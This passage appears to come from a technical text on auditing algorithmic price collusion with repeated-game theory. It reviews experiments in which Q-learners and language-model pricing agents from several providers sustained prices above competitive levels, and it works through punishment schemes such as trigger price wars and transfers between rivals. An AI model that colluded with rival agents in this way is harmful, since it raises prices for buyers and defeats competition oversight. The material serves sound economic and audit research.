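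The extra dimension slows the computation just as a third seller's payoff would. With two sellers and a 15-price grid, each round takes about 370,000 linear programs instead of 16,200. The Q-learners' own grid requires no search, because buyers do worst when both sellers charge the top price of 1.97, and sellers can sustain that price when δ is at least 0.41. Buyers then keep a surplus of 0.295.

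### The Q-learners

Calvano and colleagues gave each Q-learner a memory of one period, so it could base its price only on the last pair of prices. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither learner's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. In a typical setting this took about 850,000 periods.

The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning rate and the amount of experimentation. In the most closely studied setting it was 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per seller. At δ = 0.95, the point where both sellers earn this profit lies well inside V*. Both sellers can sustain a price of 1.78, which yields roughly this profit, whenever δ is at least 0.21.

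This verdict covers only the profits, not the strategies that produced them. In about half of the sessions, each learner's strategy was a best response to the other's along the path of play, but the two strategies very rarely formed a subgame-perfect equilibrium. When one learner was forced to cut its price, the other retaliated, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

The same experiments show that learners can collude far less than V* allows. With δ = 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16, although threats could have sustained 0.99. Extending the grid down to just below cost made harsher punishments available, which can only enlarge V*. The learners still colluded less than before, but the index stayed above 0.60.

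### Language-model sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents into the same duopoly. Each agent received its unit cost, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It had to maximise long-run profit without knowing the demand function. The main experiment used GPT-4 with two versions of the instructions, in 21 runs of 300 periods each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

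Both versions led to prices above the Nash level in the last 50 periods. The version that stressed profitability brought profits close to the monopoly level. With the version that mentioned undercutting, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit was 0.286 (after undoing the scaling by 100), which gives an index of 0.55. Telling agents to prefer earlier profit hardly changed the average price, which was 1.685. In a 2026 repetition with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that stressed profitability, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 0.272, which gives an index of 0.43.

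These averages show why an auditor should place each market's profits separately. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned 0.325, for an index of 0.89. The average profit was much lower, which implies that prices differed between sellers, between runs or over time. Different instructions are one possible source of unequal profits. When Fish and colleagues matched two agents with different versions of the instructions, the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more.

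The choice of model also affects prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the instructions that stressed profitability, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the other version of the instructions, the average price was below the Nash price. For a given δ, V* is the same in all these experiments, whichever model sets the prices.

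### Four sellers with different models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the market to four sellers and used the cheapest available model from each of four providers, with as little reasoning as the provider allowed. The sellers in a market were four copies of one model, two copies of each of two models, or one copy of each of the four models. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 periods. The results below are averages over the last 50 periods. The surplus index is 0 at the joint monopoly price and 1 at the Nash price.

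| Sellers | Mean price | Collusion index | Buyers' surplus index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

When δ is at least 0.56, V* contains the Nash and monopoly profiles and, because it is convex, every equal split between them. Sellers this patient can therefore sustain the outcome of a typical all-Claude run, in which the sellers settled on one price between 1.75 and 2.25. Profits alone can be misleading. In the all-GPT market, the average price was far above the monopoly price and buyers did worse than they would have under a cartel, but the profit index was negative, which would suggest fierce competition.

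Profit differences between sellers in the mixed markets were mostly too small to affect the verdict. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Their indices were 0.59 and 0.87, so both earned far more than at Nash. In the market with one of each model, the GPT seller's index was −0.29, a profit of about 0.047 compared with 0.082 at Nash. The threat of returning to Nash can't make a seller accept a profit below Nash, so an auditor would need the harsher punishments in V* to judge this case.

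Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs stayed at 3.00, the price that every Gemini seller posted in the first period. Each seller in those runs earned only 0.034 per period. One of them could have earned 0.54 in a single period by cutting its price to 1.79.

Whether threats could hold sellers at 3.00 depends on how low they may price. Suppose δ is 0.95 and no seller would charge less than cost. Rivals then can't push a deviating seller below 0.027 per period, so its average payoff from the cut is at least 0.053. That exceeds 0.034, so no credible threat could hold the price at 3.00. But the experiment allowed any price from 0 to 5. If all four sellers responded to a cut by charging zero for eleven periods and then moved to the monopoly price, the average payoff from the cut would be only 0.033, and the threat would be just enough. Lee describes these runs as a failure to find a good common price,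 which seems far more plausible than a threat to charge zero.

### Errors in demand and costs

Suppose both sellers in the duopoly charge 1.69. Each earns 0.301, and the true index is 0.68. The next table shows what an auditor would conclude after misestimating only one parameter. The threshold is again the δ at which a return to Nash sustains the monopoly price.

| Auditor's estimate | Threshold for δ | Collusion index |
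|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| μ = 0.20 instead of 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| μ = 0.30 instead of 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Cost 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Errors of this size change the index but barely move the threshold. If the sellers' δ is around 0.95, the verdict stays the same, and the auditor would do better to work on estimating δ than on refining the estimate of μ. If δ is near a threshold, or the split is close to the edge of V*, the auditor should recompute the sets across the range of plausible estimates and report a firm verdict only if it holds for all of them.

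### Errors from a coarse price grid

A grid can create equilibria that the market with continuous prices doesn't have. The Q-learners' grid doesn't include 1.473, and the one-shot game on it has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one with both sellers at 1.47 and one with both at 1.51. The index is about −0.02 at the first and 0.12 at the second, so an index of 0.12 on this grid can occur without collusion. The threshold for sustaining 1.93 by threatening a return to Nash is 0.39 with the lower equilibrium as the threat and 0.43 with the higher one. The laboratory market in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) allows only whole-number prices, and its one-shot equilibrium prices include 0, 1 and 2.

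Leaving out the best deviation causes a larger error. Suppose an auditor uses only the Nash and monopoly prices, 1.473 and 1.925. A firm can then undercut the monopoly price only by dropping to 1.473, which earns it 0.368 instead of the 0.412 available at 1.66. This understates the gain from deviating, so the lowest discount factor at which the threat of a return to Nash sustains monopoly pricing falls from 0.39 to 0.21. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that this threat is strong enough at discount factors between 0.21 and 0.39.

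The remedy is to calculate both the deviation gains and the payoff that a punished seller can secure for itself over every price a seller could post, even if the grid of prescribed prices stays coarse. A coarse grid can also make a sustainable outcome look unsustainable, because it omits equilibria at prices between its points. A profile just outside the outer set for 15 prices may be sustainable with 100, so the auditor should refine the grid before reporting that an outcome near the edge is not sustainable.

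## Which discount factor, and whose

In the example market, δ was 0.95 because Calvano and colleagues gave their Q-learners that value. In a real market the auditor has to find a δ, and there are several candidates.

The obvious choice is the discount factor implied by the owner's interest rate. A firm that discounts profit at 5 percent a year and reprices daily has a δ of 1.05^(−1/365), or about 0.99987. If it reprices weekly, its δ is about 0.999.

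The interaction may also end, and a 1 percent chance each day that the market disappears lowers δ to about 0.99. Replacing the pricing model has the same effect on deterrence, unless the new model reads the old price records and continues the punishment.

The discount parameter used in training is a third candidate. A daily δ of 0.95 would make a dollar received in a year worth less than a hundred-millionth of a dollar today. That value suits a seller that faces a 5 percent annual interest rate and changes its price once a year.

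For a language-model agent, the prompt may include a horizon or a δ. The number of past periods the agent reads, which is set in the program, limits the threats it can make but isn't a discount factor. Even one period can be enough to threaten permanent punishment. In the two-price game, a seller that charges High only if both sellers charged High last period will never return to High after either seller undercuts.

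A seller's promise must exceed its worst punishment by a margin of h(1 − δ)/δ. The next table gives this margin for the monopoly price in the example market, where h is 0.0742.

| Source of δ | δ | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent annual interest, daily repricing | 0.99987 | 0.00001 |
| The same, with a 1 percent daily chance of ending | 0.99 | 0.0008 |
| Training parameter of the Q-learners | 0.95 | 0.004 |
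| Prompt that sets δ to zero | 0 | No margin is enough |

A return to the Nash price costs each seller about 0.115 per period, far more than the first three margins.

With daily repricing, V* therefore contains nearly every feasible profile that gives both sellers more than their minmax payoff. On the Q-learners' grid, no seller can earn more than about 0.43 in one period, so no deviation can gain more than that. At δ = 0.99987, the sellers can sustain any pair of prices that pays each of them 0.0001 more than its worst punishment. Almost every outcome from competitive to monopoly prices is then sustainable, so finding that an outcome is sustainable is even less informative than at δ = 0.95.

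### Unequal discount factors

Sellers may also differ in patience. If each agent has its own δ_i, the two conditions for supporting a profile v become

v_i = (1 − δ_i) g_i(a) + δ_i w_i, and

δ_i(w_i − P_i(W)) ≥ (1 − δ_i) h_i(a) for every agent i.

When agents have different discount factors, a bounded self-generating set still contains only equilibrium payoffs, because the proof of the main theorem works agent by agent. But v usually no longer lies on the straight line between g(a) and w, as it does with a common δ, and it can fall outside the convex hull of the stage payoffs, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

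Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, explain this as trade across time, in which the impatient agent takes more of the early payoffs and the patient agent takes more of the later ones. In the two-price game, suppose δ is 0.5 for agent 1 and 0.9 for agent 2. Agent 1 undercuts once while agent 2 charges High, and then both charge High forever. Agent 1 averages 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, and agent 2 averages 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Any weighted average of the four stage outcomes that gives agent 1 a payoff of 5 gives agent 2 at most 2.

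The sellers can sustain this plan by threatening to charge Low forever. In the first period, agent 2 would gain 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 by charging Low but lose 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Once both charge High, agent 1 would gain 1 by undercutting but also lose 1, which is just enough to deter it.

Many other trades can't be sustained, even when both agents would average more than their minmax payoff of 2. If agent 1 undercuts once and agent 2 undercuts in every later period, their average payoffs are 3 and 5.4. But agent 1 earns nothing from the second period on, when it could secure 2 per period by charging Low, so it won't stick to the trade. Lehrer and Pauzner prove that many such trades remain unsustainable no matter how patient the agents are.

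The algorithms normally start from the convex hull, but with unequal discount factors that set may leave out part of V*, such as the profile (5, 3.6). A profile's absence from the computed sets then no longer shows that the agents can't sustain it. A safe starting set is a box that runs from each agent's lowest stage payoff to its highest, here from 0 to 6 for both. Every discounted average lies in this box whatever the discount factors, and B maps the box into itself, so the sets shrink as before. The linear programs then use a separate δ_i for each agent. Abreu and Sannikov's faster algorithm would need a new proof, because their argument about corners relies on the straight line between g(a) and w.

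If sellers reprice daily and the market might soon end, differences in interest rates alone leave little room for such trades. Two sellers with annual interest rates of 5 and 10 percent have daily discount factors of 0.99987 and 0.99974. A 1 percent chance each day that the market ends lowers these to 0.9899 and 0.9897, so the sellers weigh the future almost identically.

### Patient and myopic agents

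Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied unequal patience using a model and experiments on language-model agents. In the model, two sellers have the same cost, and seller i sells a − bp_i + dp_j, where p_j is the rival's price. Each may charge only the Nash price or one higher, collusive price, and any undercutting triggers a permanent return to Nash. Collusion lasts only if each seller's discount factor is at least D/(D + L), the usual threshold, where D is the gain from undercutting and L is the loss in each later period. A higher collusive price raises the threshold. If the rival detects undercutting only with probability ρ, the threshold rises to D/(D + ρL).

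The experiments used the demand and costs of the example market, and agents could charge any price. The main agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each agent's prompt contained the instruction to maximise discounted profit, the agent's cost and its δ, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one. It also included the agent's latest pricing plan and up to 100 periods of its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices. In the test of unequal data access, one agent did not see its rival's prices. No agent saw the demand function.

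Each setting had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row.

| Sellers | Average price | Lift over 1.47 | Periods to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, unequal data | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
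| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | Did not converge |
| One patient, one Q-learner with a fixed table | 1.51 | 2% | Did not converge |
| One patient, one Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Did not converge |

Where prices did not converge, the table gives the lowest price in the final period, averaged over runs. Convergence doesn't show that threats held prices up, since the myopic pairs also converged.

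Pairing models of different sizes slowed convergence but barely changed the final price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model kept its price fairly steady early on, and the smaller one gradually moved towards it.

The table understates the lifts for three or more sellers because it measures every lift against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls to 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Against these benchmarks, the lifts are 46 percent, 23 percent and at least 15 percent. Three sellers reached the joint monopoly price of 2.00. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but their prices stayed above the Nash level.

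The 10 percent lift with one myopic seller is also larger than the model predicts. A seller with δ = 0 would always choose the Nash price over the collusive one, so its patient rival would have no reason to charge more. But the theory allows a lift if sellers can charge any price. A myopic seller charges its best reply to the price it expects. If it expects 1.64, it charges about 1.55, and the patient seller earns 0.237 instead of the 0.223 it would earn at Nash. The patient seller keeps its price at 1.64 because a cut would make the myopic seller expect the Nash price from then on.

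This arrangement works if the patient seller's δ is at least about 0.54, and the patient seller earns the most by charging 1.64. The average price is then 8 percent above the Nash price, close to the increase in the experiment. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent charged 1.65 on average, and the myopic one charged 1.60, somewhat more than its best reply.

### Is a horizon in a prompt a discount factor?

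The DeepSeek agents behaved roughly as expected from their stated discount factors. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per setting, and the prompt again moved prices in the expected direction. On average, two patient agents charged 2.31 and two myopic agents charged 1.05.

A seller with δ = 0 whose rival charges 1.05 would do best to charge 1.33, which earns 0.079 instead of 0.023. The patient pair charged far more than the monopoly price of 1.925. If both charge 2.31, each earns 0.239, only slightly more than in the Nash equilibrium. The agents seem to have treated δ as a cue to price high or low rather than as a weight on future profit. When the patient pair were also told to avoid collusion, their average price fell to 1.04, although their stated δ was still 0.95. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, telling agents to prefer earlier profit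 had hardly any effect on prices.

Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma can test the same thing, because the chance of another round acts as a discount factor. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which Q-learners responded to this chance but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents largely did not. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that cooperation was almost the same whether the chance was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. But with its payoffs, mutual cooperation is sustainable at any δ of 0.5 or higher, so perfectly rational agents could have cooperated equally often in all three conditions. The result therefore doesn't show that the models ignored the future.

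A better test uses values on both sides of the threshold. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) set the chance of another round at 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, in a game where the threshold is again 0.5. Google's Gemini defected more as that chance fell, as the theory suggests. OpenAI's model remained highly cooperative even at 0.25, where mutual cooperation is not sustainable. Both models received the same prompt, so an auditor can't infer an agent's δ from its instructions alone.

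Models may also respond to whether a game has a known end without working out what that implies. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models decide how much to contribute to a common pot. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known last round. Yet they did not cut their contributions in an announced last round, when nobody could punish them any more. But Teo also cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models did defect in the last round.

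Sometimes the prompt contains no horizon. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures* first judged cooperation against the prediction for a game with a known end. Its corrected version (2026) notes that the program always stopped after 15 rounds, but the prompts didn't include this limit. Cooperation could therefore have been an equilibrium. An auditor needs the prompts as well as the settings in the program that runs the agents.

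### Measured time preferences

*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 today and a larger sum one month to five years later. The annual interest rates that best fit their choices ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompt specified a rate, the 15 models tested followed it in at least 94 percent of choices.

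With daily repricing, these rates imply discount factors between 0.9997 and 0.9999. If the choices carried over to pricing, switching models would make almost no difference to V*. But choosing correctly between two sums is much easier than working out how a price cut today will affect a rival's prices for months.

Other measurements are less consistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

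They also tested whether 30 models respected a deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when the money would be useful only if it arrived before a deadline one to five years away. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, chose the late payment about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most models' choices did not fit standard discounting.

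Prompts can also shift these preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much a model's choices change between prompts that favour the present and those that favour the future. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future.

If an agent gives extra weight to the present, no single δ describes how it discounts the future. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, show that equilibrium payoffs can still be computed recursively. But the computation requires stable preferences, which many of these models don't appear to have.

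The owner's δ, adjusted for the chance that the interaction ends, is the best default for an audit because the owner keeps the profits, writes the prompt and can replace an agent that earns too little. The audit should use a δ stated in the prompt only if tests with several values, above and below a threshold, show that the agent's prices respond as the theory predicts.

### Reporting the lowest sufficient δ

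The auditor should compute V* over a range of δ and report the lowest δ that supports the observed outcome. If all agents share the same δ, V* never shrinks as δ rises, so the auditor can find this threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Starting from the interval between 0 and 1, ten halvings leave a range about 0.001 wide.

The outer approximation gives a discount factor below which the outcome is certainly not sustainable, and the inner approximation gives one above which it certainly is. If the gap between these two discount factors is wide, the auditor should report both.

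When two sellers in the example market charge the same constant price, the threat of returning to the Nash equilibrium gives a quick upper bound on the threshold. The first three prices in the next table are averages from the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, and the last is the monopoly price.

| Common price | δ at which a return to Nash is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0.08 |
| 1.62 | 0.11 |
| 1.80 | 0.26 |
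| 1.925 | 0.39 |

Any plausible owner who reprices daily is far more patient than this. The auditor can then report that impatience would not prevent collusion at these prices, without choosing an exact δ. If the sellers' discount factors differ, the auditor should report which pairs support the outcome. For example, in the arrangement with a price of 1.64, one seller needs a δ of about 0.54 and the other can have a δ of 0.

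The choice of δ matters more when sellers meet rarely. Suppose ten firms set prices once every five years, when a large contract comes up for renewal, and discount profit at 10 percent a year. Their δ is 1.1^(−5), or about 0.62. With the demand and costs of the example market, the threat of a return to Nash sustains the monopoly price only if δ is at least 0.75, so the auditor would have to compute whether harsher punishments could sustain it.

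## When agents do not see each other's actions exactly

The sellers in the example market can read each other's prices. In other markets, sellers give discounts privately, and a rival sees only the effect on sales or on the market price. Weak demand has the same effect, so the rival can't be sure that anyone cut prices. Economists call this situation imperfect public monitoring when all agents see the same noisy signal. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti originally developed their method for this case.

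### Price wars although nobody cheats

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also depends on random demand. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger price. When the price falls below the trigger, they all produce their one-period Nash output for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

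In equilibrium no firm exceeds its share, so the price falls below the trigger only when demand is weak, and every firm knows this. The firms start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each could expand output and blame demand. During the war each firm's output is its best reply to the others' output, so none wants to leave early.

In one example, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in each week of restraint, and a price war lasts ten weeks. Restraint then lasts 40 weeks on average, so a price war breaks out about once a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

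In this model, price wars keep the cartel together. Observers had usually taken them as signs that a cartel was breaking down, and some concluded that the authorities did not need to intervene. An auditor who sees prices collapse and recover with no apparent change in costs or demand shouldn't count that as evidence of competition.

### A promise for each signal

Suppose actions a lead to the public signal y with probability ρ(y | a). The agents' future can depend only on what they all see, so there is now one continuation payoff w(y) for each signal. A set W supports a profile v if there are actions a and promises w(y) in W such that

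v_i = (1 − δ) g_i(a) + δ Σ_y ρ(y | a) w_i(y), and

v_i ≥ (1 − δ) g_i(a′) + δ Σ_y ρ(y | a′) w_i(y)

for every agent i and every a′ that differs from a only in agent i's action. Here g_i(a) is an expected payoff. With perfect monitoring, a deviation always led to the worst punishment. Now it only makes some signals more likely, and those signals can also occur when everyone complies. The second condition covers each deviation separately, because a small price cut may be harder to detect than a large one.

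The matching solution concept is perfect public equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy depends only on past public signals and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every sequence of signals. Since all agents know which signals have occurred, their strategies from any such point on are again a perfect public equilibrium of the same game. The self-generation theorem and the shrinking procedure therefore still apply. According to Karabegovic, the restriction to public signals rules out no equilibrium payoffs as long as agents don't randomize privately. Agents who do can sometimes reach other payoffs by also conditioning on their own past actions.

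### The cost of false alarms

In the two-price game, suppose the public signal is either good or bad. It is bad with probability p if both sellers charge High and with probability q if one cuts its price. Let v be the best payoff each seller can get if the two are treated alike after every signal. After a good signal they continue as before, and each seller's future is worth v. After a bad signal it is worth only v − x.

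A price cut gains 2 today and raises the probability of losing x from p to q. It doesn't pay if δ(q − p)x ≥ 2(1 − δ), so the smallest sufficient loss is x = 2(1 − δ)/(δ(q − p)). The sellers suffer this loss with probability p even when nobody cheats:

v = (1 − δ) × 4 + δ(v − px).

Inserting x and solving for v gives

v = 4 − 2p/(q − p) = 4 − 2/(q/p − 1).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the best payoff is 3, so the sellers lose half of what collusion could add to the Nash payoff of 2 because of false alarms. The formula doesn't contain δ, so more patience doesn't reduce this loss. Patience affects only whether the sellers can make the punishment harsh enough. No seller can get less than 2, so x can be at most v − 2, which requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p). In the example, δ must be at least 10/11, compared with 1/2 under perfect monitoring.

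| p, both charge High | q, after a price cut | Best equal payoff | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | No δ is enough |

A signal that misses most price cuts but rarely gives a false alarm supports higher profits than one that catches nearly every cut but gives a false alarm in one period out of ten. If a cut no more than doubles the probability of a bad signal, equal treatment can't sustain High prices at any δ.

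At δ = 10/11, a single bad signal must lead to Low prices forever. At δ = 0.95, a price war of 14 or 15 periods is enough. But High prices last only ten periods on average before the next false alarm, so the sellers charge Low about 59 percent of the time. An auditor checking prices in a random period would probably find them at the competitive level.

When a signal can take many values, the sellers also have to choose which values trigger a punishment. Under the formula, the best values are those that are much more likely after a cut than under restraint. yyasuda (2010), in *green porter model and aps1986*, quotes Pearce's explanation of how this applies to the cartel in the 1986 model. A milder punishment has to follow a wider range of signals, and a wider range separates cheating from bad luck less well. The best cartel therefore uses the harshest punishment and the narrowest range. After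 each period it either restarts the best equilibrium or begins the worst one, so its members only ever produce two quantities. Pearce and colleagues extended this "bang-bang" property to a broad class of games.

Noise also changes the effect of frequent repricing. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, note that under perfect monitoring, shortening the period is equivalent to lowering the interest rate. This is why daily repricing brings δ so close to 1. When signals are noisy, a day's sales usually contain less evidence of a price cut than a week's. Daily repricing may therefore lower q/p, and so the best payoff, even though it raises δ.

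### Punishing one seller at a time

In Green and Porter's model, firms sell identical goods at a common price, so they can't tell who cheated and have to punish everyone. If the signal shows which firm probably cheated, the firms can transfer profit from that firm to its rival instead of reducing everyone's profit.

Suppose there is a separate public signal about each seller, bad with probability 0.1 if that seller charges High and 0.3 if it charges Low. A seller with a bad signal pays its rival 10. Charging Low earns a seller 2 more but raises its expected payment by 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it gains nothing. If both charge High, each seller receives as much as it pays on average and earns 4 instead of 3. If refusing to pay leads to Low prices forever, sellers will pay as long as δ is at least 5/6.

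Payments between rivals would be strong evidence of an agreement. Instead of paying, a suspected seller can keep its price High for a while and let the rival undercut it. This lowers the sellers' total profit from 8 to 6 in those periods. But suspicions against the two sellers partly cancel over time, so patient sellers need to make up only the difference this way. Karabegovic cites a folk theorem by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), which shows that very patient agents can sustain almost every feasible payoff profile above the minmax if public signals reveal enough about who deviated.

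Treating the agents unequally can help even when the signal doesn't identify who cut its price. Suppose a bad signal has probability 0.1 if neither agent cuts its price, 0.2 if one does and 0.3 if both do. Treating the agents equally cannot sustain payoffs above the Nash payoff. But if the plan allows agent 1 to charge Low while agent 2 charges High, only agent 2 has to be deterred from cutting its price. Whatever agent 2 loses after a bad signal can go to agent 1, so false alarms no longer reduce their total profit. The agents share a total of 6, and if they are very patient, they can take turns charging Low and each earn close to 3.

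### Karabegovic's algorithm

Karabegovic's program computes the set of perfect public equilibrium payoffs for two agents. Its inputs are the payoff table, δ and the probability of each signal for each combination of actions.

1. Start with all feasible profiles that give each agent at least its minmax payoff, and store this set W as a list of corners.
2. Convert the corners into an equivalent list of inequalities.
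3. For each combination of actions, find all ways of promising one profile from W after each signal that satisfy the incentive condition. Calculate the payoffs that these promises support today.
4. Join the results for all combinations, add their weighted averages, and list the corners of the new set.
5. Repeat until the area changes by less than a chosen threshold.

In one of Karabegovic's examples, a prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The signal is bad with probability 1/3 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after one defection and 3/4 after two. At δ = 0.9, the program stopped after 44 rounds. At δ = 0.8 or below, only the Nash payoff remained. The formula for false alarms, adapted to these payoffs, gives 2 − 1/(1.5 − 1) = 0, the same as mutual defection. Any cooperation that remains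 at δ = 0.9 must therefore treat the two agents differently.

The other example is the market of two unequal firms with low, medium and high outputs, now with four signals. Each signal gives each firm its own good or bad mark. A firm's mark is always good after low output, good half the time after medium output and never good after high output. At δ = 0.9, the computed set covers nearly every feasible profile above the minmax. If both firms keep their output low, neither gets a bad mark, so false alarms don't reduce their profits. But they need more patience than with perfect monitoring, which lets them sustain low output forever at δ = 0.4. With these signals, only the Nash payoffs remain at δ = 0.5 or below.

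The program would be too limited for an auditor to use in most markets. It allows at most three actions per agent and is efficient only up to four signals. It approximates the set only from outside, so it can't certify that a profile is sustainable. Boundary smoothing saves time, but with it the program can't reliably rule a profile out either.

The linear programs of Judd and colleagues can be adapted to larger games because both conditions are still linear in the promises. With two sellers and ten signals, each program has 20 unknowns instead of two. The guarantee for the outer set still holds for public strategies without private randomization.

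### When each agent sees its own signal

Often the agents have no signal in common. Each seller sees its own sales but not what its rival sees. This is called private monitoring, and it undermines even simple threats.

Suppose both sellers plan to charge High and to start a price war after a bad private signal, and that their signals are independent. A seller that gets a bad signal knows that its rival charged High, because that was the plan. Its signal contains no information about the rival's signal, so it considers the rival just as likely to start a war as after a good signal. The seller therefore faces the same decision after either signal. Unless it is indifferent between the two prices, it will charge the same price in both cases, so its rival has no reason to fear that cutting its price will start a war.

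The recursive method fails when signals are private because it requires all agents to know which promised payoffs their play is meant to deliver. Each agent instead has to guess what the others saw and what they believe it saw. Play from the next period on is then generally not an equilibrium of the original game, so a single set of promised payoffs can't describe it.

Sugaya (2012) nevertheless proved a folk theorem for general private monitoring, which had long been an open problem. The theorem shows that very patient agents can cooperate, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to compute the set of payoffs they can sustain at a given δ. Prokopovych and Smith (2003), in *Subgame Perfect Correlated Equilibria in Repeated Games*, recount that earlier papers recovered the recursive method by letting agents announce their signals publicly, which creates a shared history. An auditor should therefore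 check whether sellers who can't observe each other's prices have some way to exchange sales data.

### Q-learners that see only the market price

Green and Porter thought that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate on a trigger price. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) found in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* that Q-learners can develop similar behaviour without such an agreement.

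In their market, two learners choose outputs between 70 and 105. The price equals a demand level minus total output, where the demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Production costs nothing. Each learner sees only last period's price. The Nash output is 100 per firm, and the joint monopoly output is 75 per firm. With δ = 0.95, the average collusion index over 1,000 sessions was 0.76.

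| What learners see | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both past outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Past price only | 0.90 | 0.76 |

When demand was constant, letting the agents see only the price raised the index, possibly because a smaller table is easier to learn. Random demand by itself lowered the index by about 4 points. Calzolari and colleagues attribute a further drop of 9 points to imperfect monitoring, and a drop about twice as large when demand shocks were larger.

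Rational agents would not have lost anything to this noise, so the learners' lower profits must come from how they learn. If both firms produce 75, the price is 140 or 160. A firm that expands its output lowers both possible prices, and at least one of the new prices could not have occurred if both had produced 75. For example, if one firm expands to 95, the price is 120 or 140, and 120 reveals the expansion. By punishing only such prices, the firms detect any expansion with a probability of at least 50 percent and never punish when both produce 75. If the punishment is a permanent return to the Nash output, they can sustain the full monopoly outcome when δ is at least 0.64, or 0.83 with the larger shocks.

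The learners fought price wars after weak demand. When the price fell, they raised output, but by too little to keep the price down, so their next response was milder and the market gradually recovered. A learner that remembers one period can't count how long a war has lasted, but because the punishment fades, it can tell from the current price how far the war has progressed. The index was still 0.73 with three firms and 0.67 with four.

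Other experiments suggest that the kind of noise matters. Compte (2023) found in *Q-learning with biased policy rules* that Q-learners have more trouble resuming cooperation when each receives its own random payoff shocks. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments, hiding one seller's prices from the other lowered the average price but left it above the Nash level.

### Agents that know more than past prices

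AI agents can also have more information than the standard model allows. They may be copies of the same AI model, share a vendor, exchange messages or read each other's code. Any of these can let them sustain outcomes outside V*.

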